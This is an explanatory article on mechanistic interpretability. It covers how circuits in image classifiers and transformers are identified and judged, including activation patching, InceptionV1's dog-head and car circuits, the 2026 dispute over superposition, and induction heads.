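# Circuits in deep networks: how reasoning steps are composed across layers

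## What a circuit is, and what would show that a network reasons in steps

A circuit is a subset of a neural network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out an identifiable computation. Researchers look for circuits because training specifies what a network should output but not how to compute it. They call this field mechanistic interpretability. Much of it concerns reasoning, particularly whether a network that answers correctly has gone through the intermediate steps a person would expect.

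A language model, which is a network trained to predict how a text continues, will usually complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Two different computations could produce that word. One part of the network might link Dallas to Texas, and a later part might link Texas to its capital. Or the network might have learned a direct association between Dallas and Austin, two names that often occur together, and not use Texas at all. The output is the same in both cases, so only examining the inside of the network can show which computation it used.

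Such a prompt is a multi-hop question, which requires chaining two or more facts. The unstated intermediate answer, here Texas, is the bridge entity. A shortcut is a route to the right answer that skips the bridge entity. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, name two sources of shortcuts. The training text may have mentioned the starting entity and the answer together, or the answer may be so common that a guess based on frequency succeeds. A network with a working two-step circuit can handle any city whose state it has learned, while one that has only stored pairs of cities and answers can handle only the cities in those pairs.

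### The parts of a transformer

A neural network consists of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives. These numbers are the network's activations, and a neuron is a unit that produces one of them. A forward pass runs an input through all the layers once. In a language model, each pass predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, so generating a sentence takes many passes.

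Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector at each token position, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. The vector is known as the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. The processing happens in two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones. MLP layers, which are made of neurons, process information within one position. If h is the residual stream that enters a layer, the layer computes

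h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

and passes h″ on. Since each step is an addition, the final vector is simply the starting vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have contributed. A last matrix, the unembedding, turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are called logits, and the token with the highest logit is the likeliest continuation. In the Dallas prompt the prediction comes from the last position, the word "is", whose vector contains nothing about Dallas at the outset. Attention heads have to bring that information over.

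A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, usually as a direction in the space of its activations. The further the activations point in the "Texas" direction, the more strongly the "Texas" feature is present. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons, by giving them overlapping directions. There is room for the extra features because a thousand-dimensional space has only a thousand mutually perpendicular directions, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition is still a hypothesis, citing work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons for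 all its features.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) treats the forward pass as a graph whose nodes are components and whose edges are the interactions between them. A circuit is a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. The nodes can be whole attention heads and MLP layers, or features. A graph of heads shows where information travels but not what it is. A graph of features is easier to read, but researchers generally have to extract the features with a second, approximate model, and its errors carry over into the circuit.

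### How many steps fit into one forward pass

Information in a forward pass only moves from earlier layers to later ones. If Texas first appears in the residual stream at layer 20, only the layers after 20 can use it to find the capital. A network that stores the needed facts only in its early layers will fail, and a long enough chain of dependent lookups will need more layers than the network has.

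Reasoning written out as text avoids this limit. When a model writes "Dallas is in Texas", those tokens become part of the input to the next pass, so Texas is available from the first layer. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Opening the Black Box*, call this explicit reasoning, or chain of thought, and call reasoning within the activations implicit. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that transformers gain little power if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with input length, but can solve sequential problems they otherwise could not if it grows linearly.

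The usual rule, as *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (2026) gives it, is that a question with k hops needs about k layers in a single pass, because each attention layer allows one round of communication between positions. At least some tasks need fewer. *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (2025) describes a known construction that follows a chain of k references through a prompt with only ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, so a thousand hops would take eleven. The network joins neighbouring links into pairs, then pairs into fours, doubling its reach with each layer. This requires all the links to be in the prompt at once. It has no obvious counterpart for the Dallas example, where the facts are in the network's weights and the second lookup depends on the result of the first.

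There are also proofs of impossibility, though they constrain real models only loosely. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu about a transformer with L layers, H heads per layer, d dimensions per head and p bits of precision. Such a transformer cannot compose L functions in sequence if H × d × p is at most n^(1/2^(4L)), where n is the length of the input. For two layers and a million tokens, that bound is about 1.06. Even for a small model with 12 heads of 64 dimensions at 16 bits, H × d × p is 12,288, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem proves that a bottleneck exists but does not locate it for any network in use.

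*Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models on questions about birth years. A one-hop question asks for a person's birth year, while a two-hop question requires going through an intermediate person. Every model scored at least 99.1% on one-hop questions. On two-hop questions, most stayed near random guessing, and only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing. Commercial models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* used questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. It reports that Gemini 3 Pro, answering with no written steps, got 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. *Physics of Language Models* also notes that a model that can take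 two hops per written step could in principle reason twice as deep with the same amount of text.

### Three grades of evidence

Researchers cannot tell from accuracy figures like these whether the network used the bridge entity to reach a particular answer. They can test for this in three ways, listed from weakest evidence to strongest. They can decode the bridge entity from the activations, show that removing it makes the answer worse, or swap it for another entity and get the answer that matches the new one.

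The simplest decoding tool is the logit lens. It multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, as if that layer were the last, and shows which tokens score highest. If "Texas" ranks high in the middle layers and "Austin" only later, the order fits a two-step computation. The method fails where a layer stores information in a different format from the final layer's. In an example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the logit lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. The tuned lens corrects for this by training a small translation for each layer. Barez and colleagues warn that the translation may hide intermediate steps because its training target is the network's final output. Researchers can also train a classifier, called a probe, to detect a concept in the activations.

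All of these tools can detect a concept in the activations that doesn't contribute to the answer. A language model might represent Texas only because text that mentions Dallas is likely to mention Texas soon, while "Austin" comes from a stored association.

Ablation tests whether a network depends on a component. The researcher sets the component's contribution to zero or replaces it with an average, then lets the rest of the pass run as usual. Setting it to zero is cruder, because later layers may rely on the component's typical value. Wang and colleagues found the results of zero ablation noisy and instead used the average over similar prompts, which removes only the information that differs between them.

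If the score for "Austin" falls, the ablated part mattered, but it may have carried the name of the city, or the fact that the question concerns a capital, rather than Texas. Ablation can also push the network into a state that never occurs in normal operation, so a fair test also ablates the same number of random components and compares the damage. A small effect doesn't prove that a component is unused, because some networks contain backup heads, which contribute to the answer only once the usual heads are disabled. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites a case in which such backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

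Swapping representations gives stronger evidence. If a researcher replaces the representation of Texas with that of Illinois and the output changes from "Austin" to "Springfield", general damage is an unlikely cause, since there is no reason it would produce the capital of Illinois in particular. A later section examines a swap of this kind that Anthropic's researchers carried out on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

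### Activation patching, with a worked example

The standard way to swap is activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with the one from a different input and measures the effect on the output. Suppose that the clean prompt asks about Dallas and the altered prompt is identical except that it asks about Chicago. As a measure, take the lead of the correct answer to the clean prompt: the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Springfield". In this invented example the lead is 4 on the clean prompt and −1 on the altered one. The researcher runs the clean prompt and saves its activations, then runs the altered prompt while overwriting the residual stream at one position and one layer with the saved vector. The lead is now 3. The patch has recovered

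(3 − (−1)) / (4 − (−1)) = 4/5 = 80%

of the difference between the two prompts. By repeating this for every layer and position, the researcher obtains a map of where the relevant information is at each stage.

The map shows where the two prompts differ, and they differ in the city as well as the state. A patch at the city's position in an early layer could therefore recover nearly all of the effect by putting "Dallas" back. A better source for the patch would be a prompt that identifies Texas without naming a city, such as one asking for the capital of the state with the postal code TX. If activations from that run change the answer to the Chicago prompt to "Austin", a stored link between Dallas and Austin cannot explain the change.

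A patch can raise the recovery percentage without restoring any correct information. In the altered run the network favours "Springfield", and the lead is −1. A patch that only disrupts the computation and makes the two answers equally likely raises the lead to 0, which the formula above counts as a recovery of 20%. Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the difference in logits to other measures, but they advise checking the individual logits too. The percentage also becomes unstable when the clean and altered prompts have similar leads, and it can exceed 100% or fall below zero.

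Patching works in both directions, and the results can differ. Copying clean activations into the altered run tests what is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying altered activations into the clean run tests what is necessary to maintain it. Suppose the altered prompt changes both the state and the request, so that the correct answer is the largest city in Illinois. Restoring Texas alone will not bring back "Austin", because the request is still wrong, but corrupting either the state or the request in the clean run will break the answer. Now suppose a network has both a two-step route through Texas and a stored link from Dallas to Austin, each strong enough by itself. Corrupting one route will not change the answer, so an experimenter who tried only that direction might conclude that the network does not use Texas. Path patching helps distinguish such routes by restricting the replacement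 to the connection between two chosen components.

A clean swap shows that the network *can* compute the answer from the bridge entity, but not how much it normally relies on that route. The result also holds only for the kind of prompt the researcher tested. The claim that similar circuits form in other networks, known as universality, needs separate evidence.

### Judging a whole circuit

After tracing a set of components, researchers need to check whether it accounts for the behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for this that later work still uses. Let F(M) be the average lead of the correct answer when the whole network M runs on a set of prompts, and F(C) the average lead when everything outside the circuit C is ablated.

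Faithfulness is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the whole network on the task, so the gap between F(M) and F(C) should be small. This test is not enough when a network has two parallel routes to the answer, because either route alone would pass. Completeness therefore requires that removing any subset K of the circuit's components from both the circuit and the network leaves them with about the same lead. If C contains only the route through Texas, removing that route leaves C with nothing, while the full network still answers "Austin" from its stored association. This difference shows that C is incomplete. Minimality rules out unnecessary components. For each component in the circuit, there must be some set of others whose removal makes that component's own contribution clearly visible.

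Of the three, completeness is the hardest to establish. A circuit of 26 components has about 67 million subsets, so researchers test only a sample and may miss those that would show the circuit is incomplete. Faithfulness is easier to measure, but a high score can mislead. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), a circuit of 79 attention heads kept about 60% of the full model's margin, and an enlarged circuit of 189 heads did better than the full model. A score above 100% doesn't mean the explanation is better. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how it can arise when a circuit leaves out components that work against the correct answer, and those components are part of what the network does. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

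## Dog heads and cars in an image classifier

The search for circuits began with image classifiers. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, then at OpenAI, studied InceptionV1, a 2014 network that learned to sort photographs into categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures. They read circuits directly off the weights instead of patching activations. Weights are numbers, set during training, that determine how strongly each neuron affects the neurons of the next layer. They are the same for every input, so a circuit found this way, unlike a patching result, describes what the network does with any photograph. However, a weight between two neurons can't be interpreted until someone knows what both neurons respond to.

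Olah and colleagues made three claims. The first is that features are the basic units of neural networks, that they correspond to directions in a layer's activations (often single neurons), and that researchers can understand them. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They presented all three as speculative and compared them with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong. If universality failed, circuits would still exist, but studying one network would reveal little about the next. Researchers would then have to concentrate on a few important models and hope that these did not change every year.

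### Reading a grid of weights

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network with no attention heads or token positions. Each neuron is a small detector that the network applies with the same weights at every position in the image.

Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to find out what a neuron detects. The method starts from an arbitrary image, usually noise, and calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation. It then changes the pixels to raise the activation, and repeats both steps many times. For some neurons in an early layer named mixed3b, the result is reliably a picture of curves. They also looked at dataset examples, the ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron most. These photographs show what the neuron responds to in practice and might reveal a second, unrelated kind of stimulus that the synthetic image doesn't show.

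Once the neurons in two neighbouring layers have labels, the weights between them become readable. In a layer with 5 × 5 convolutions, a neuron b at position (x, y) has the activation

b(x, y) = max(0, c + Σ wₐ(i, j) · a(x + i, y + j))

where the sum runs over every neuron a in the previous layer and over the 25 positions around (x, y), and c is a constant. For each pair of neurons there are therefore 25 weights, which fit in a 5 × 5 grid. A positive weight at the top left means that b fires more when a has fired up and to the left of it. A negative weight means that b fires less.

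The curve detectors in mixed3b respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each one prefers a different orientation, and together they cover the full circle. They get most of their input from simpler curve detectors and line detectors in the layer before. The grid of weights from a simple curve detector to a full one of the same orientation has positive values along a curve, with zeros or small negative values around them, so the full detector fires when small curves line up along a larger one. Simple detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights along the same curve. For a full detector with a different orientation, the whole pattern of weights is rotated to match.

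These grids simplify the network slightly. InceptionV1 performs each of these steps in two operations, first reducing the previous layer to fewer channels and then applying the 5 × 5 weights. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two together, which leaves out a step where the network sets negative values to zero. They also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

### The evidence for curve detectors

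Other researchers doubted that neurons like these detect the features they are labeled with. A neuron labeled "curve" might respond to some texture that often occurs alongside curves. Olah and colleagues answered with seven kinds of evidence, which they recommended for testing other features.

| Evidence | What the researchers found | Does it involve an intervention? |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualization | Optimising an image to activate the neuron produces curves | Yes, on the image |
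| Dataset examples | The photographs that activate the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation | No |
| Synthetic examples | Drawn curves activate the neuron near its preferred orientation; straight lines and sharp corners do not activate it strongly | Yes, on the image |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one detector gradually stops firing and the next one starts | Yes, on the image |
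| Feature implementation | The incoming weights amount to a method for detecting curves | No, though the weights are the actual mechanism |
| Feature use | The neurons that take input from curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces | No, for the same reason |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights that the researchers set by hand from their understanding reproduce much of the neuron's behaviour | Yes, by rebuilding the neuron |

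Olah and colleagues say that feature visualization establishes a causal link, because everything in the final image is there to make the neuron fire more. By that standard, the drawn curves and rotated photographs are also causal evidence, and arguably better evidence, because the experimenter changes one property at a time. The handwritten circuit shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce a curve detector.

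The seven tests show that InceptionV1 detects curves and passes this information to neurons that plausibly use it. They don't show how much the network's classifications depend on curve detectors, because none of them removes one and measures whether the network then misclassifies photographs. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that a curve detector might respond to a second, rare kind of stimulus that their tests missed.

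Half of the evidence for universality came from curve detectors, which Olah and colleagues found in InceptionV1 and in three image classifiers with different designs, AlexNet, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. The other half came from high-low frequency detectors, which fire when one side of a patch contains fine detail and the other side is smooth. These detectors help locate the edge of an object against a blurred background, and the researchers had not expected to find them. The researchers also saw a couple of such low-level features in networks trained on Places365, a collection of photographs of places, and in plain convolutional networks they trained from scratch.

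They called this evidence "anecdotal". It concerns simple features from early layers, which have much the same problem to solve in all image classifiers. To show that *circuits* recur, someone would have to find the same features in several consecutive layers of several networks, then show that the weights between them have the same structure. They had not done that for any circuit. They also pointed out that two neurons in different networks can fire on nearly the same photographs while detecting different things, such as fur and a dog's body, so a high correlation between neurons would not prove that they detect the same feature. A later section covers tests that other researchers have run since.

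### Dog heads facing left and right

The dog-head circuit is a better example than curve detection of a network building one concept out of others, because curves are still close to the pixels. ImageNet has around a hundred categories of dog, so InceptionV1 has many neurons for dogs. Some of its later neurons respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. The circuit that produces this response spans four layers.

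In the first three of these layers, the network has two mirrored pathways, one with neurons for left-facing dog heads and their parts, and the other with matching neurons for right-facing ones. Each neuron receives positive weights from earlier neurons in its own pathway and negative weights from those in the opposite pathway, so any initial difference between the two grows from layer to layer. Some neurons respond to a head together with a neck, and their weights are positive for a head only on the side where it would be if the animal were facing that pathway's direction.

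In the fourth layer, neurons receive positive weights from both pathways and fire for either orientation. Olah and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases". The positive weights from the two pathways extend from the centre of the grid in different directions, so left-facing and right-facing heads activate the same copy of the neuron when their snouts are at the same point.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows what the negative weights achieve. Let L and R be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let each side subtract the other before the union:

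L′ = max(0, L − R)

R′ = max(0, R − L)

D = L′ + R′

If L is 5 and R is 1, D is 4. If L is 0 and R is 5, D is 5. But if both are 5, D is 0, so the dog-head neuron doesn't fire for a jumble of eyes, fur and snouts that fits both orientations equally well. The neuron fires for "left or right, but not both", which is the logical operation XOR. The real weights are graded, so the circuit only approximates XOR, and Olah and colleagues claim only that it has XOR-like properties. They report other circuits that approximate AND and OR.

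The comparison with logic is apt because each quantity the circuit combines has a meaning of its own. "Dog head facing left" is an intermediate result, roughly as Texas is in the Dallas question. The network could have learned to fire for any mixture of dog parts, however arranged, and would probably still have classified many photographs correctly. Olah and colleagues were surprised that it learned to separate left-facing heads from right-facing ones.

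The network may also use a more direct route. A side note in *Zoom In* mentions pathways through which parts of a head influence the later head detectors without passing through the left- and right-facing neurons. These are the counterpart of a shortcut in a language model. *Zoom In* gives no figure for how much of the final activation comes from each route. One could investigate this by ablating the left-facing pathway. If the later neurons then stopped responding to left-facing heads but still responded to right-facing ones, their response would depend on the separate pathways. *Zoom In* describes a plan to test its account by editing weights and checking whether the network's behaviour changes as predicted. The essay's evidence for the dog-head circuit is the labels of the neurons and the pattern of the weights between them.

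### A car among the dogs

A neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars. Its weights from window detectors are positive at the top of the grid and its weights from wheel detectors are positive at the bottom, so it fires when there are windows above wheels.

Olah and colleagues found that the car neuron's output went to several neurons in the next layer that seemed mainly to detect dogs, rather than to another car detector. They concluded that the network had first built a clean car feature and then mixed it into neurons with another purpose, which they called superposition. Since a photograph rarely shows a car and a dog in the same place, a later layer could still distinguish the two.

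Storing the car feature this way works only if later neurons can recover it. Suppose the car feature weakly activates three dog neurons at once, while any dog strongly activates only one of them. A later neuron could then detect cars by responding when all three are weakly active. None of the three neurons could identify a car by itself, and a researcher who examined them one at a time would see what looked like dog detectors that sometimes fire for cars by mistake.

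The other well-known example was neuron 4e:55, the 55th in layer 4e, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues rejected the idea that these might share some subtle property, because feature visualization produced separate images of cat eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. They regarded such polysemantic neurons as a serious obstacle to interpreting circuits. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can tell from the weight alone which of them matter.

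Many researchers therefore stopped working with neurons and tried to extract the underlying features. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied it to the network from *Zoom In*. The neurons in mixed3b miss some curve orientations, and the autoencoder found additional curve detectors for them. It also split some polysemantic neurons into parts that each have a single meaning. We would expect both results if the network stores some features across several neurons.

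### Cammarata's re-examination

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, now at the interpretability research company Goodfire, withdrew the interpretation of both examples that he had helped make famous. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis. The thesis is that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that most of what looked like arbitrary mixing had ordinary causes.

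He objects to the car circuit because "nothing reads that combination". If no later neuron responds to the particular mixture of dog neurons, the network isn't storing a car there. He adds that he never saw another circuit of this kind and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published one.

*推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, an October 2026 article on the Chinese technology news site 雷峰网, reports that Cammarata's team used AI agents to trace gradients through the circuit and ablate parts of it. They concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object is symmetrical and faces the camera head-on. Many photographs of dogs and cars fit that description. The car signal passes through these neurons, picks up the information that the object faces forward, and continues to later neurons that classify cars and others that classify dogs.

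According to the new account, neuron 4e:55 detects a V shape. Besides cat faces and car fronts, it fires for the pointed faces of foxes, flames and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels lower its activation. This account contradicts *Zoom In*, which says the neuron does not respond to anything that cats and cars have in common. 雷峰网's list of examples omits the furry legs, which a V shape explains less obviously.

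Feature visualization misled its own developers because, according to 雷峰网, the optimisation makes whatever changes to the image raise the activation fastest. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur tend to appear in the optimised images even when the neuron mainly responds to an outline. Cammarata's team constrained the optimisation to follow the way real photographs activate the neuron, and also looked at what suppresses it most. The earlier argument that feature visualization is causal still holds in a narrower form. Whiskers in the image may well have raised the neuron's activation a little, but that doesn't show that the neuron detects whiskers. The researchers had used the same tools to name the neurons in the dog-head circuit, so those labels may need checking too.

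### The retraining tests

Even if both examples were misread, researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layers, because so many seemed to respond to mixtures of unrelated things. Cammarata attributes this to the network's design. He trained a version of the same size on the same data, adding improvements from later designs that were meant to help deep layers learn, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret.

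Cammarata then trained versions over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them readable at every size. If networks combined unrelated features when they ran short of neurons, the small versions should have been the hardest to read. Instead, their neurons covered broader categories. For example, a small network had a single neuron for cars in general, while larger networks had several neurons for particular kinds of car.

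A harsher test cut the layer with the curve detectors from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. InceptionV1 has no residual stream, so information cannot bypass a narrow layer. 雷峰网 reports that all ten neurons were interpretable. One responded to curves and rings and replaced ten separate orientation detectors, and two responded to the various kinds of circle. It also reports that features from a sparse autoencoder responded to a range of stimuli several times broader than the original neurons did. Cammarata's conclusion is hard to reconcile with the extra curve detectors that *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* found using sparse autoencoders.

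The ten-neuron test is limited evidence because it covers only an early layer. Superposition, as Olah and colleagues described it, is useful only for features that seldom occur together, such as cars and dogs. Edges, curves and circles occur together in almost every photograph, so mixing them would cause constant confusion. A network might merge similar features in an early layer and still combine unrelated ones in a late layer, where the features are rarer. The 300-fold range of sizes is better evidence on whether unrelated features are combined, because it concerns the whole network.

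Cammarata explains the remaining odd neurons by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron first learns to respond to one thing, then to neighbouring things, then to neighbours of those. In an example from 雷峰网, a neuron for rapeseed flowers grows to include yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and ends up firing for broccoli. Somebody who saw only the flowers and the broccoli would think the mixture was arbitrary. Cammarata retrained the original design, followed the least readable neurons he could find through training, and saw them spread step by step into related territory. His case depends on such observations, because almost any two things can be connected after the fact with enough intermediate steps. Whether a neuron with this history has one meaning is also debatable, since a researcher who wants to predict when it will fire still has to know all the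 kinds of things it responds to.

### Replies to the essay

The essay drew both enthusiasm and scepticism. MIT Technology Review reported on the dispute on 19 October, and *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises what the critics told the magazine or had written elsewhere. Christopher Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but does not think it changes the overall picture of interpretability much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that it gives the public an unrealistic impression of the field. He estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models.

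Hilton's number is compatible with the claim that nearly every neuron is readable, because the two measure different things. A person can give every neuron in a layer a sensible label and still be unable to say how thousands of them jointly produce an answer. In InceptionV1, for example, Olah and colleagues had labels for the dog-head neurons and weights for the connections, but they had not measured how much each pathway contributed. In his reply, as *Media Monitor* reports it, Cammarata accepts that some readers have taken his claims too far, says that the news is not a full solution, and leaves open how much combinations of neurons matter.

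Potts's complaint now applies less to the vision results, which include ablations and retrained networks, though the reported percentages still depend on what a person accepts as a single concept. The critics care more about language models, for which Cammarata's essay gave only preliminary estimates, such as that roughly 90% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function when positive and negative activations are counted separately. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published the technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which argued that language-model neurons are sparse, easy to describe and predictable. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) welcomed the work but noted that nobody outside the companies knows whether it applies to commercial models with unpublished designs.

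Two further studies from the same month give mixed evidence on how practical it is to trace circuits through individual neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a language model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold, so tracing a circuit neuron by neuron means following far more of them in a larger model.

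## Repeated patterns and indirect objects in small language models

Attention heads are harder to read than the neurons of an image classifier because their fixed weights determine how they choose which earlier tokens to draw on, and that choice changes with the text. To see how heads combine across layers, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic started with transformers that had only one or two layers and no MLP layers. They found a mechanism called the induction head. A year later, Wang and colleagues traced a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small, which OpenAI had released in 2019. Both are early results on networks that are tiny by current standards.

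### The two halves of an attention head

At each token position, a head computes a query vector from the residual stream. It also computes a key vector at that position and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more attention the head pays to the key's position. The head then averages the contents of all these positions, weighted by attention, transforms the result and adds it to the residual stream. If xᵢ is the residual stream at position i, then

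score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ · W_QK · xⱼ

output(i) = W_OV · Σⱼ A(i, j) · xⱼ

where A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, which the head obtains by turning the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. The query-key matrix W_QK determines where the head looks, and the output-value matrix W_OV determines what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues showed that researchers can study the two separately. Any two positions that attend equally to the same token receive the same contribution from it.

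In a one-layer model, this arrangement produces what Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, patterns of three tokens in which the first may be far back in the text. For example, a head might learn that "mind" is likely after "keep" and then "in", and "bay" after "keep" and then "at". The query-key half can link both "in" and "at" to "keep", but the output-value half raises "mind" and "bay" together, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues found many such errors in the weights. They also found that 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model mostly copied tokens from earlier in the text to places where those tokens often fit.

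### Why an induction head needs two layers

Suppose a text introduces someone called Priya Nair, and the name "Priya" comes up again a few sentences later. "Nair" is then a good guess for the next token, even if the two names never appeared together in the training text. For simplicity, treat each name as one token. Two heads in different layers can make this prediction:

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. The residual stream at "Nair" now contains the information that the preceding token was "Priya".
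2. An induction head in the second layer acts at the later "Priya". Its query matches keys that carry the information "the preceding token was Priya", so it attends to "Nair". Its output-value half copies "Nair" and raises that token's logit.

A single layer of attention can't do this in the same way. Its heads receive only the tokens and their positions, and nothing at "Nair" records which token came before it. If "Priya Nair" were common in the training text, the query-key weights could store the link between the two words, but that would not help with a new name. A head could also attend from the later "Priya" to the earlier one, since the tokens match, but it would retrieve only "Priya", because information in a transformer never moves backward from "Nair" to the token before it.

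Elhage and colleagues call this connection key composition, because the earlier head's output changes the later head's keys. In query composition, an earlier head changes the later head's queries, which also changes where the later head attends. In value composition, an earlier head changes what the later head copies.

They tested the mechanism on random tokens repeated three times. Ordinary word statistics are useless on such a sequence, yet the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the previous occurrence. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, later tested the explanation of why one layer fails. They changed the architecture so that each key was a blend of the current token's key and the previous token's:

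k′ⱼ = s · kⱼ + (1 − s) · kⱼ₋₁

where each head learns its own s between 0 and 1. This gives the second-layer step what it needs without a previous-token head. One-layer models with blended keys developed an ability to learn from earlier text that ordinary one-layer models never acquired, and deeper models developed it sooner than usual.

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a minimal version of the in-context learning task in a modified transformer. They proved that training stays within a 19-dimensional subspace of the network's parameters, and found in experiments that three of those dimensions account for the induction head's appearance. The time until it appears grows with the square of the context length.

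### How much learning from context they explain

Language models can pick up patterns from a prompt without any change to their weights, an ability called in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues measured it by comparing a model's loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It should be lower at the 500th token because the model has more preceding text to use.

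They followed 34 transformers through training. In all but the one-layer models, the difference jumped from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed during the same period. Ablating these heads removed much of the improvement in small models, and almost all of it in small models without MLP layers.

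Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models too. They had no ablations for their largest models and rated that part of their evidence as correlational. The idea was plausible because some heads that copy random sequences also do more abstract matching. One head in a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters attended from words in one language to the corresponding place in a translation. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, even when the words differed. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a mathematical account of some of this flexibility, showing that the circuit can combine evidence from partial matches of different lengths, much as older statistical language models did, instead of only copying after an exact match.

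Work since 2025 has narrowed the proposal. "In-context learning" can also mean few-shot learning, in which a prompt gives several worked examples of a task and the model completes a new one. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task, such as giving a country's capital. Adding that output to a run without useful examples can make a model perform the task.

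Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some heads score highly as both types, so they repeated the test with those heads left intact. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, whereas removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. On Olsson and colleagues' 2022 loss measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models, although the gap shrank with model size. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because the loss measure mainly captures how well a model reuses earlier text, which is a poor guide to whether it can learn a task from examples.

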